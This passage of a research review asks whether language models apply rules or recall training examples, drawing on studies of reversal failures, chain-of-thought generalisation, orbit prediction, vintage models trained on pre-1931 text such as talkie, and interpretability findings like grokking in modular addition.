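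The influential documents for reasoning questions tended to show a method instead. For the slope questions, the top 100 documents included one with the formula or a program for it in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers differed.

This is good evidence that the models hadn't stored the answers. It is weaker evidence of conceptual generalisation, because putting new numbers into a formula from the training data is still filling in a template. Ruis and colleagues also chose kinds of problem that the models solved at least 80 per cent of the time, so the results are weak evidence of how the models handle unfamiliar problems.

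One limit of the method is that its sample of about 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data, could have missed rare documents that mattered more. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because the high-scoring documents were so clearly relevant. They also left out the influence of fine-tuning and relied on several approximations. In one encouraging check, they removed the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained a model, and its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

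### Rules and analogies

A model that handles a new case correctly may have learned a rule, or it may be comparing the case with similar ones it remembers. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the Allen Institute for AI tested this on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that was also trained on the Pile (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025, *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*). They used English adjectives, which become nouns by adding -ness or -ity. They invented 200 adjectives that never occur in the Pile, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and checked whether GPT-J gave a higher probability to the -ness noun or the -ity noun.

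They then fitted two kinds of simpler model to the real adjectives in the Pile. One kind extracts rules, while the other compares each new word with stored examples. Both kinds predict "friquishness", because almost every real adjective in -ish takes -ness, so words like "friquish" couldn't distinguish between them. Adjectives in -ive and -ous are less regular. For "pepulative", the rule-based models predicted -ity, the usual ending after -tive. GPT-J predicted "pepulativeness", apparently because of similar words such as "manipulativeness", which occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, compared with 26 for "manipulativity".

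Overall, the best example-based model agreed with GPT-J on 68.8 per cent of the -ive words and 70.3 per cent of the -ous words. The best rule-based models agreed on 66.2 and 65.7 per cent. The margins were small, and the one for -ive was not statistically significant.

Real words provided stronger evidence. GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occurred more often in the Pile, even for the most regular endings. A rule that builds each noun afresh would not explain that difference. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that GPT-J forms all these nouns by analogy. Their results count against the idea that GPT-J always builds regular nouns by rule, but it could also remember common words and use a rule for unfamiliar ones.

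People seem to use analogy for these nouns too, so the study doesn't show that language models lack rules where clear rules exist, as in arithmetic. But people appear to count each known word once, whereas GPT-J gives more weight to more frequent words. When 22 English speakers chose between the endings, GPT-J agreed with the majority on 63.2 per cent of the -ive words and 50.3 per cent of the -ous words. GPT-4 agreed less often, on 44 and 40 per cent. In the University of Oxford's news item about the study, *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*, senior author Janet Pierrehumbert says the models' lack of abstraction probably helps explain why they need so much more language data than people do.

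### Held-out combinations

Searching the training data can show where an answer might have come from. Researchers can test whether a model needs such a source by choosing the training data themselves and holding some cases back. A well-known early example is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). It pairs commands in a tiny version of English with the actions they call for, so "jump twice and run" is paired with JUMP JUMP RUN. According to *Transcoding compositionally* (2019), it has 20,910 examples, built from four verbs and a few words such as "left", "thrice" and "after".

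The difficulty depends on how one divides these examples between training and testing. With a random split, nearly every test command closely resembles some training commands. In a harder split, the network sees "jump" only on its own during training, alongside "walk twice", "run twice" and so on, and then has to carry out "jump twice". *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that recurrent networks, the usual design for language at the time, averaged 100 per cent on the random split and 12.5 per cent on the "jump" split. They also did very badly when the test commands required longer action sequences than those in training.

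The failure depended partly on the networks' design. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that convolutional networks did better, but their mistakes followed no clear pattern, which suggests that they hadn't fully learned the rules either. SCAN also had weaknesses as a test. In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings, Baroni and colleagues reversed the task, giving networks the actions and having them produce the command. Networks that did well on SCAN didn't necessarily do well on this version.

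In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported much better results with a Transformer trained on many small exercises. Each exercise had its own invented word meanings, so memorising what a word meant in one didn't help in the next. The network had to work out the meanings from a few examples and combine them. It did this about as well as people in the same kind of test, though it still had trouble with outputs longer than those in training. The earlier failures were therefore at least partly due to the training, which had never required networks to combine words in this way.

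### Facts learned in one direction

Large language models see far more varied text than a SCAN network, but fine-tuning can still leave surprising gaps in what they learn. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the data paired made-up celebrities with made-up achievements. One sentence said that Daphne Barrington was the director of "A Journey Through Time". After fine-tuning on such sentences, a model given only the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random name.

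The same models can often reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, which suggests that the problem is not a failure to grasp what "is" means. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning and in-context learning with matching data. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the celebrity sentences, and separately gave it the whole set in its prompt. The model then had to pick the right name for each description from four options.

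Accuracy was close to 100 per cent when the sentences were in the prompt, but close to zero after fine-tuning, which is worse than guessing. The fine-tuned model kept choosing names that had come after a description in training, even though they belonged to other people. Before fine-tuning, the model had scored about as well as chance, so it didn't already know the answers.

A likely explanation is that fine-tuning makes the description more probable after the name, which does little to make the name more probable after the description. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use it in either direction. Experiments with different training methods support this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in text, scored about 80 per cent on one version of the task, where Llama scored zero. Golovneva,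 Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, also got much better results by training on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact in the reversed text.

As a less direct remedy, Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training data in its prompt and write out what followed from it, such as reversed statements. They then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. This raised accuracy on the celebrity questions to about the level reached when the data were in the prompt. In effect, the model applied a rule it already had and stored the results.

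Putting the data in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning in other tests. One used a network of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words replacing the real ones. Fine-tuning alone led to some correct reversals, perhaps because related facts supported the same answer. When the only fact given about a category was the larger group it belonged to, putting all the data in the prompt barely helped. The main experiments used a single model, and the invented words may themselves have made the tasks harder. Even so, the experiments show that a failure after fine-tuning is poor evidence that a model lacks a concept, because the model may have the concept and not apply it to what it has just learned.

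### Written reasoning

A model can often do better if it writes out intermediate steps before answering. This is called chain-of-thought reasoning. The steps may look like a general method even when the model is following a familiar pattern. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two operations on strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. For each problem, the model had to apply two operations in a row and write out the result of each.

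When the test used the same pairs of operations as the training, small models got every problem right. When the researchers trained them on three of the four possible pairs and tested them on the fourth, accuracy fell to 0.01 per cent. It fell to zero when the training was less similar to the test, for example when it included only one pair.

The models' mistakes suggest that they were copying the nearest familiar pair of operations. A model that has never learned to apply the alphabet shift twice might shift the letters once and then move the first letter to the end. It would correctly turn APPLE into NCCYR, but then produce CCYRN instead of returning to APPLE.

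Conversely, some models gave right answers after a wrong step. They had been trained only to shift letters along the alphabet and then move the first letter. When the researchers asked for the operations in reverse order, the models wrote the wrong middle step every time, but their answers were always right because the order doesn't affect the result. Someone who checked only the answers would have concluded that the models had generalised perfectly.

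Changes in length and format also caused errors. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often by adding or removing letters so that the output had four. The results were similar for models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and for two larger fine-tuned models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning depends on how closely a problem matches the training data. They support this with a mathematical bound, which says that with high probability

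test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a sampling term

Here B is the largest possible error, and Δ measures how different the training and test data are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The bound is correct but doesn't imply that models will fail. If no test problem could have occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, although the error can never exceed B. The bound therefore doesn't constrain the results of the experiments with entirely new pairs, and a model that had learned the general rule would also satisfy it.

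The experiments are convincing for these models, but the training did little to favour learning a general rule. With two operations, there are only four pairs, and a model can do perfectly in training by learning each pair separately. That strategy was useless in Lake and Baroni's exercises, where the meanings kept changing. Zhao and colleagues also found that models learned the missing pair quickly when examples of it made up only about 0.015 per cent of the fine-tuning data. They take this as a sign that models need similar examples. It could equally mean that the models had already learned the separate operations and only needed to learn that this combination was allowed.

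### Predicting orbits

In the letter puzzles, a failure to generalise shows up as a wrong answer. The more worrying case is a model that predicts new examples almost perfectly without learning the rule behind them. Astronomy offers a natural test, because Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' paths as ellipses long before Isaac Newton explained them. Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r:

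F = G m₁m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter Transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, about 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. This task should have been easy if the model had learned Newton's law while predicting orbits.

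After training on 1 per cent of the forces in our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues' Transformer predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with thousands of solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's predictions. Five different samples produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The search itself worked, because it found the correct law every time when applied to predictions from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues describe what the Transformer had learned as a collection of narrow heuristics, and found similar gaps in models of the board game Othello.

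Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the set-up caused much of the problem. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the model had to learn that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places, and it had learned this only partly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

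They also changed how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). With only two positions, the force became almost perfectly readable (about 0.999) and the ellipse less so. This makes sense, because over a short time step Δt a planet's next position is approximately

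rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aₜ(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes. A network that receives only the last two positions therefore has good reason to calculate the acceleration. One with 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue it, and this actually gave more accurate long-range predictions.

This reply shows that a Transformer can represent the force, but it doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. Choosing two positions gave the network a large hint about the form of the law. All the suns had the same mass, so the force on a planet depended only on its position, whereas Vafa and colleagues had varied the mass. Liu and colleagues also looked for the force inside the network instead of testing whether the model could use it in a new task. Both studies show that accurate prediction doesn't require Newton's law. The ellipse was a real generalisation, since it worked for new orbits,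 but it wouldn't help predict how an apple falls.

### From small models to large ones

One small model is enough to refute a general claim, such as the claim that any model that predicts well has learned the underlying law, but it can't show that larger models share its weaknesses. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, differ from small models in size, variety of training data and later training, which often includes reinforcement learning.

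Model size has had different effects in different experiments, and nobody could have predicted the direction of all of them from the small models alone. Merrill and colleagues found more copying in larger models, while Ruis and colleagues found that the larger of their two models relied less on individual documents when reasoning. GPT-4's choices of noun endings were less like people's than GPT-J's were. In the letter puzzles, size made little difference.

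Variety in the training data may matter more. A model trained on billions of documents has had to combine the same words and operations in many different ways, somewhat like the network in Lake and Baroni's exercises. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tests a related idea by training models on abstract, rule-governed data before ordinary language, code or mathematics. The benefits appeared first in small diagnostic tasks and then in larger models trained on practical material. This suggests that models can learn some general ways of handling information separately from facts, but it doesn't prove that they apply rules to new kinds of problem.

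Vafa and colleagues also ran their force test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of 2025. For each of five solar systems, the prompt gave 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without labelling these numbers as forces. The models had to predict the remaining values. Because the examples were in the prompt, the problems with fine-tuning didn't apply.

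Most of the predictions were poor, even though textbooks on Newton's law are surely in the training data. The pattern wasn't hard to find for anyone who thought to look. In the example Vafa and colleagues published, multiplying either of the two known values by the square of the distance gives about 0.0212. The test was small, and writing out hundreds of values may have been part of the difficulty, but it is still a good example of a model failing to use a law it could probably have stated on request.

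Invented words give researchers some control over what is new to a model, even when its training data are secret. *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* gave GPT-3.5 words from artificial languages in its prompt and asked it to name new scenes. The names were more systematic when the language was more regular. In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) told vision-language models that bears, all bears or some bears were "daxable". Like children aged four and over, the models were most willing to apply the word to a particular bear after "all bears" and least willing after "some bears". The models' internal representations reflected what each statement implied more than how it was worded.

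In such tests, only the words are new. The models were almost certainly trained on many sentences with "all" and "some", so the experiments can show that they apply a familiar pattern to an unfamiliar word, but not where they got the pattern. Vintage language models give researchers more control because their training data lack whole inventions and events.

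## Models trained only on old text

A vintage language model cannot have memorised an idea first published after its training data end. If a model trained only on text from before 1931 writes a working program in Python, a programming language released in 1991, it cannot have copied the program. A date cutoff is therefore one of the strongest tests of novelty, as long as the training data contain no later text.

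Telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date would be much cheaper than training one only on old text, but models do this badly. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, gave Llama 3.3 70B a cutoff year and asked whether a named battle, war or other event had ever occurred. The cutoff was always the year of the event or up to nine years earlier, so the right answer was no. With a plain instruction, the model answered correctly 72 per cent of the time. The best prompt, which made it restate the cutoff and recall relevant facts with their dates, raised this to 89.5 per cent. Questions about the consequences of later events were harder. GPT-4o chose the right answer to 50.5 per cent of them, and only 25.1 per cent when told to think step by step, perhaps because the reasoning brought in more facts from after the cutoff. *Reading or Remembering?*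 (2026) lists similar failures in economics, where a model that has memorised what happened can seem to have forecast it.

Hiding the names doesn't always stop a model from recognising a theory either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model with 20 billion parameters could tell which of two rival accounts reinterpreted the evidence. Three of the five cases came from the history of science, including Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's ether. The model was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names and 48 per cent with invented ones, where guessing would give 50. Even with invented names, it got relativity right every time, because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) identifies the theory. To find out whether a model could have invented relativity, researchers therefore need one whose training data doesn't include it.

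### Talkie learns some Python

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The researchers also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Comparing the two models helps show whether a low score comes from the old text or from the size of the model.

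The Python test used several such pairs of vintage and modern models and HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Each problem gives the first lines of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model has to write the rest. The prompt also included a few other Python functions, chosen at random, as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem and passed if at least one program was correct, a measure called pass@100. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training data included code, but the vintage models improved slowly as they got larger.

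The published example of a success involves a simple cipher. The prompt includes a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. It numbers the letters from 0 for a to 25 for z, adds 5, and takes the remainder after dividing by 26, so that the end of the alphabet wraps round to the beginning. For instance, y is 24, and 24 + 5 = 29, which leaves a remainder of 3, or d. The prompt then asks for a function that decodes the result. Talkie repeated the encoding line but changed + 5 to − 5. To decode d, its program calculates 3 − 5 = −2, for which Python gives a remainder of 24, or y.

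Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is plausible, since the line contains three plus or minus signs and changing either of the others would have broken the program. But a model making small edits roughly at random might also make the right one in 100 attempts, so it would help to know how many attempts worked. Some luck was also involved, because a model trained on text up to 1930 had no obvious way to determine how Python handles remainders of negative numbers. In C, the remainder of −2 is −2, and the same line would fail for the letters a to e.

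Levine and colleagues acknowledge that every correct program from the vintage models was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. The notation was completely new to the models, but people had been undoing addition with subtraction, and writing ciphers, long before 1931. The test therefore shows that a model can apply a familiar relation in an unfamiliar notation, which is more than filling in a template but much less than learning to program.

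### Leaks and poor scans

Later text can get into old collections when a library records the wrong date for a book or a modern editor adds an introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing runs of words that suggested a later date, but an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters still produced text that clearly reflected Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter model can also produce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

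In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe a less obvious source of leaks in their vintage model, TypewriterLM. They found that it had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 from later volumes of series that began before 1913. These volumes passed the filter because the catalogue gave the year each series started.

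One way to check a cutoff is to measure how surprising a model finds descriptions of events from different years. The usual measure is

surprise in bits per byte = −log₂ P(description) / length of the description in bytes

where P is the probability that the model gives to the description. Levine and colleagues did this for almost 5,000 events from a New York Times feature. Talkie's surprise rose after 1930, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in other vintage models, while a modern Llama model stayed about equally surprised throughout.

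An average like this can hide individual leaks, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about 1,744 events. The instruction-tuned version of talkie gave the right year and some correct further information for 34.5 per cent of the events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 after it. When they didn't require the year, it recalled 0.9 per cent of the later events. This is reassuring, but a model that recalls only a third of the events it should know about may also have read about later events that it can't recall. Before instruction tuning, talkie recalled only 2.9 per cent of the earlier events.

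How much a leak matters depends on the test. Knowing who was president in 1936 doesn't help a model write Python. Luo and colleagues also had to remove web addresses and fragments of HTML, the code behind web pages. Any that remained would be a bigger concern for a programming test than a president's name.

Poor scanning also limits the models. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, training on old text from conventional scanning software gave only 30 per cent of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer AI systems read old pages more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which the training text is meant to exclude.

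Partly for this reason, talkie's lower scores don't simply measure how much its twin has memorised. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap between the two models, and they performed similarly on basic language and number tasks. Levine and colleagues suspect that bad scans and the different mix of subjects explain much of the remaining gap.

### The Einstein test

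The Python test gives a model examples of something new. In the more ambitious Einstein test, a model given only what people knew before a scientific breakthrough has to make the breakthrough itself. Levine and colleagues mention a version from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

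In a full version of the test, a panel of experts would choose the breakthrough and check that the training data contained nothing later. The panel would explain the problems scientists faced at the time, without drawing attention to the facts that turned out to matter. The model could ask for the results of any experiment that was possible then. To pass, it would have to produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

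The choice of date matters a great deal. Einstein had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity in 1907, and had published it by 1911. A model with Hassabis's cutoff could have read about it, and would mainly have to find the mathematics that turns it into a theory. (Einstein published in German, so a model trained on English text would have less to go on.)

Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis, which *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) cites as a recent attempt at this kind of test, used earlier cutoffs. Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, on text from before 1900. The training text for a second model of the same size ends just before Einstein's papers of 1905. According to its model card, *GPT-1905*, this text came to about 40 billion tokens. It covers Lorentz's ideas about electrons and Max Planck's first results, but not special relativity or photons,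 and the project didn't rediscover relativity.

Partial successes are difficult to score. Suppose a prompt describes how light knocks electrons out of metal, and a vintage model answers that light must consist of separate particles. It may be repeating Isaac Newton, who believed the same thing. A model with a 1905 cutoff could also have taken the idea of fixed portions of energy from Planck. Einstein's proposal was more specific. Light of frequency f delivers energy in amounts of hf, where h is Planck's constant, so an electron can leave the metal with at most

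E = hf − W

where W is the energy it takes to free the electron. The electrons' maximum energy should therefore rise in a straight line with the frequency, which experimenters confirmed only about ten years later. A model that worked this out would have done much more than one that wrote a promising sentence about particles.

A success might also be partly due to modern models. A vintage base model only continues text, so researchers have to train it to answer questions. Luo and colleagues point out that GPT-1900's instruction tuning used answers that a modern language model had written freely. Such answers could contain later ideas or ways of thinking, even if they never mention relativity.

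Talkie's developers were more careful, and first fine-tuned it on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. But they then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, the earlier 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles. A judge that rates only how well a model follows instructions probably teaches it little physics, but one that rated answers about gravity could steer it towards relativity without ever stating the theory. Luo and colleagues avoided most of this problem by allowing only answers built from the words of a historical passage and a short list of function words.

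Hints are harder to rule out, because every description of a scientific problem contains some. Choosing the three or four experiments that led to relativity, out of the hundreds that puzzled physicists, is already part of the discovery. Researchers could mix the important results with equally puzzling ones that led to no discovery. They could also publish every answer the model gives, since someone who knows the correct theory can easily pick out one good guess among hundreds of bad ones.

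### Zahavy's missing jump

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks that today's language models would fail the test however much they had read. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) starts from three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If rain makes streets wet and it has rained, then the street is wet. Induction finds the rule from many cases of rain and wet streets. Abduction starts from a surprising result, such as a wet street on a clear morning, and proposes an explanation. Zahavy argues that models have mastered induction and are getting good at deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap that scientific invention needs.

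Zahavy's main example is general relativity, because little in the data pointed to a new theory. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravitational and inertial mass are equal, as Newton's theory assumed. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction couldn't supply the new principles either, because it has to start from existing principles. According to Zahavy, Einstein found them by imagining the physical experience of a falling observer, and a language model has no such experience to draw on. Zahavy proposes connecting models to simulated worlds in which they can act.

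The history is good evidence against the view that discovery is just fitting data, but it counts less clearly against language models. Zahavy accepts that a model might notice that Maxwell's constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time. Such a conflict is also an error signal, and a model can find it in books. Zahavy also says that the grid puzzles of the ARC benchmark, which give two to five examples of a hidden rule, already require an abductive leap. If so, models that solve them can form explanatory hypotheses and lack only one way of forming them, physical imagination.

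The main evidence that this way is necessary is Einstein's statement that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. But he described the observer falling from a roof in words, and readers can follow the argument without having had that experience. Zahavy also cites an orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues as evidence that models rely on shortcuts, although the result depended partly on how Vafa and colleagues set up the training.

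Mathematics is another difficulty. Zahavy limits the proposal about physical simulation to the physical sciences but says the abductive leap is necessary in every field. If any of AI's recent mathematical discoveries needed such a leap, models can make one.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) looks instead at Planck in 1900, when observations of radiation contradicted the prediction of classical physics. The error was obvious, and the difficulty was to propose a possibility that the old theory didn't contain. It would be useful to test models on both cases. A model that could manage Planck's step but not Einstein's would support Zahavy's emphasis on the missing error signal, while one that failed at both might be too weak.

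### What a small model's failure shows

At present, when one of these models fails at a task, the most likely explanation is that the model is weak. Luo and colleagues tested several models on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice school science questions (unrelated to the ARC grid puzzles) on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. The table shows the base models' scores and the share of events before the cutoff that the instruction-tuned versions recalled with the right year.

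| Model | Training text up to | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | not tested |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder school questions, so its failure to discover relativity is almost no evidence about whether a language model could. Qwen3-4B did much better than talkie with less than a third of the parameters, so size isn't the only problem.

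Some of the difference comes from the style of the questions. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test about everyday situations in nineteenth-century prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2 to 54.0. But a difference remains even on period questions. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, talkie struggled even to fill in missing words, a task on which recent reasoning models score above 90 per cent.

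A failure would be more informative if the model had first passed an easier version of the test. Researchers could give it Einstein's assumptions and ask for the consequences, which Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly work out. If it couldn't, its failure to come up with the assumptions wouldn't be evidence of a particular weakness in abduction. Researchers could also give the easier version to a modern twin, which has probably read about relativity. If the twin failed too, a lack of later knowledge would be an unlikely explanation.

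Larger vintage models would help most, but they have been slow to arrive. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues hoped to release one at the level of GPT-3 that summer. In September, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, still described talkie as one of the largest. The other recent models are smaller. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces vintage models trained on pre-1918 Polish text, lists TypewriterLM and the 4-billion-parameter Ranke-4B as the larger-scale projects with historical cutoffs.

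The supply of old text also limits how capable these models can be. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Motif 3 was trained on about 12.5 trillion. A vintage model may therefore be unable to match today's best systems unless researchers find ways for models to learn much more from each page. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* also suggests inventing artificial worlds with hidden laws and testing whether a model can find a simple theory of them. Researchers could then test the most capable models directly, because no book contains the answer.

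## Evidence from inside the network

Vintage models are still too weak to settle much, so researchers also study how more capable models calculate their answers.

A language model is a stack of layers containing many simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from earlier in the network and produces a number called its activation. A feature is a pattern of activations, in one neuron or many, that corresponds to something recognisable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a number ending in 6. A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they affect each other and the answer. For example, if a model carries when it adds, it should have a circuit in which features for the two right-hand digits activate a "carry" feature, which raises the next digit by one.

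### Reading a state and changing it

The easiest way to find features is to look for internal activity that matches something outside the model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave the open model LLaMA3-70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it supply the word. With 24 examples in the prompt, it gave exactly the right word 89 per cent of the time. The researchers also measured how similar the model's internal activity was for different concepts. These measurements correlated at 0.78 with people's similarity ratings, compared with 0.46 for an older method based on word vectors.

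The model's concepts are therefore organised somewhat like people's, but a correlation can't show that it uses this organisation to answer questions. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to pick a sport silently and then name it. Just before it answered "soccer", they found a pattern for soccer in its internal activity. When they replaced this with an equally strong pattern for rugby, Claude answered "rugby", so the pattern must have been part of how Claude produced its answer.

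Dalton's carry in Olmo 3 failed this kind of test, so it may have only reflected the computation without affecting it. A successful change isn't perfect evidence either, because a strong enough change might force an answer that the model would normally reach some other way. The evidence is more convincing when the change affects only the steps that should depend on it.

### Modular addition

The clearest example of a network learning a rule comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used 113 numbers instead of 12, which gives 12,769 possible sums. They trained a one-layer Transformer on 30 per cent of the sums and tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol,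 so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes just before 6.

The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it had not been trained on, so it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. Such delayed generalisation is called grokking.

By studying the network's parameters, Nanda and colleagues found that it had learned to turn numbers into angles. On a clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and adds two angles x and y using these identities:

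cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 8 + 7, this gives

cos(240° + 210°) = (−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(−0.5) = 0

sin(240° + 210°) = (−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or three o'clock.

The network then gives each possible answer a score of cos(x + y − z), where z is that answer's angle. On the clock, the right answer, 3, scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1. On a clock with 113 numbers, neighbours would be only about 3° apart and score almost the same. The network separates their scores by adding up the scores from five circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers. If the circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up about −2.

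Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's output. Its error rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies (one for each circle). When they removed everything else, its error fell by 70 per cent, so the other parts had been making its answers slightly worse.

They could also track the rule as it developed. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training sums. Over the next 8,000, the circuit for adding angles grew, although accuracy on new sums hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. The training penalised large parameters, and the rule needed smaller ones than the memorised answers did. Networks trained without this penalty or something similar did not grok, and with enough training data, accuracy on new sums rose without a delay.

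Someone who tested the network halfway through training would have concluded that it had only memorised, even though much of the rule was already in place. Poor accuracy on new cases is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a network has learned no rule. The network's success was also limited, because the new sums only recombined 113 familiar symbols. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier findings that different training settings can produce different circuits for this task.

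Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use a less interpretable method, because researchers who looked for the same kind of waves found every frequency in use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the choice of mathematical tool. When the modulus is prime, every number except 0 can be written as a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. With a modulus of 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Analysing the numbers by their exponents left only a few frequencies, and the network turned out to be doing addition again. A network that looks complicated may therefore be using a simple rule that nobody has yet found the right method to detect.

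### A board inside a network

In an influential early experiment in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for something richer than a single rule. They trained a Transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. The network received only the names of the squares in the order they were played, without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict legal moves.

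Li and colleagues could nevertheless work out from the network's activity which squares were empty and which held black or white discs. When they changed a disc in this internal board, the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the changed board. This worked even for positions that could never arise in a real game, so the network can't have been recalling similar games. Neel Nanda and others later found that the board was easier to read in terms of "mine" and "yours" than black and white.

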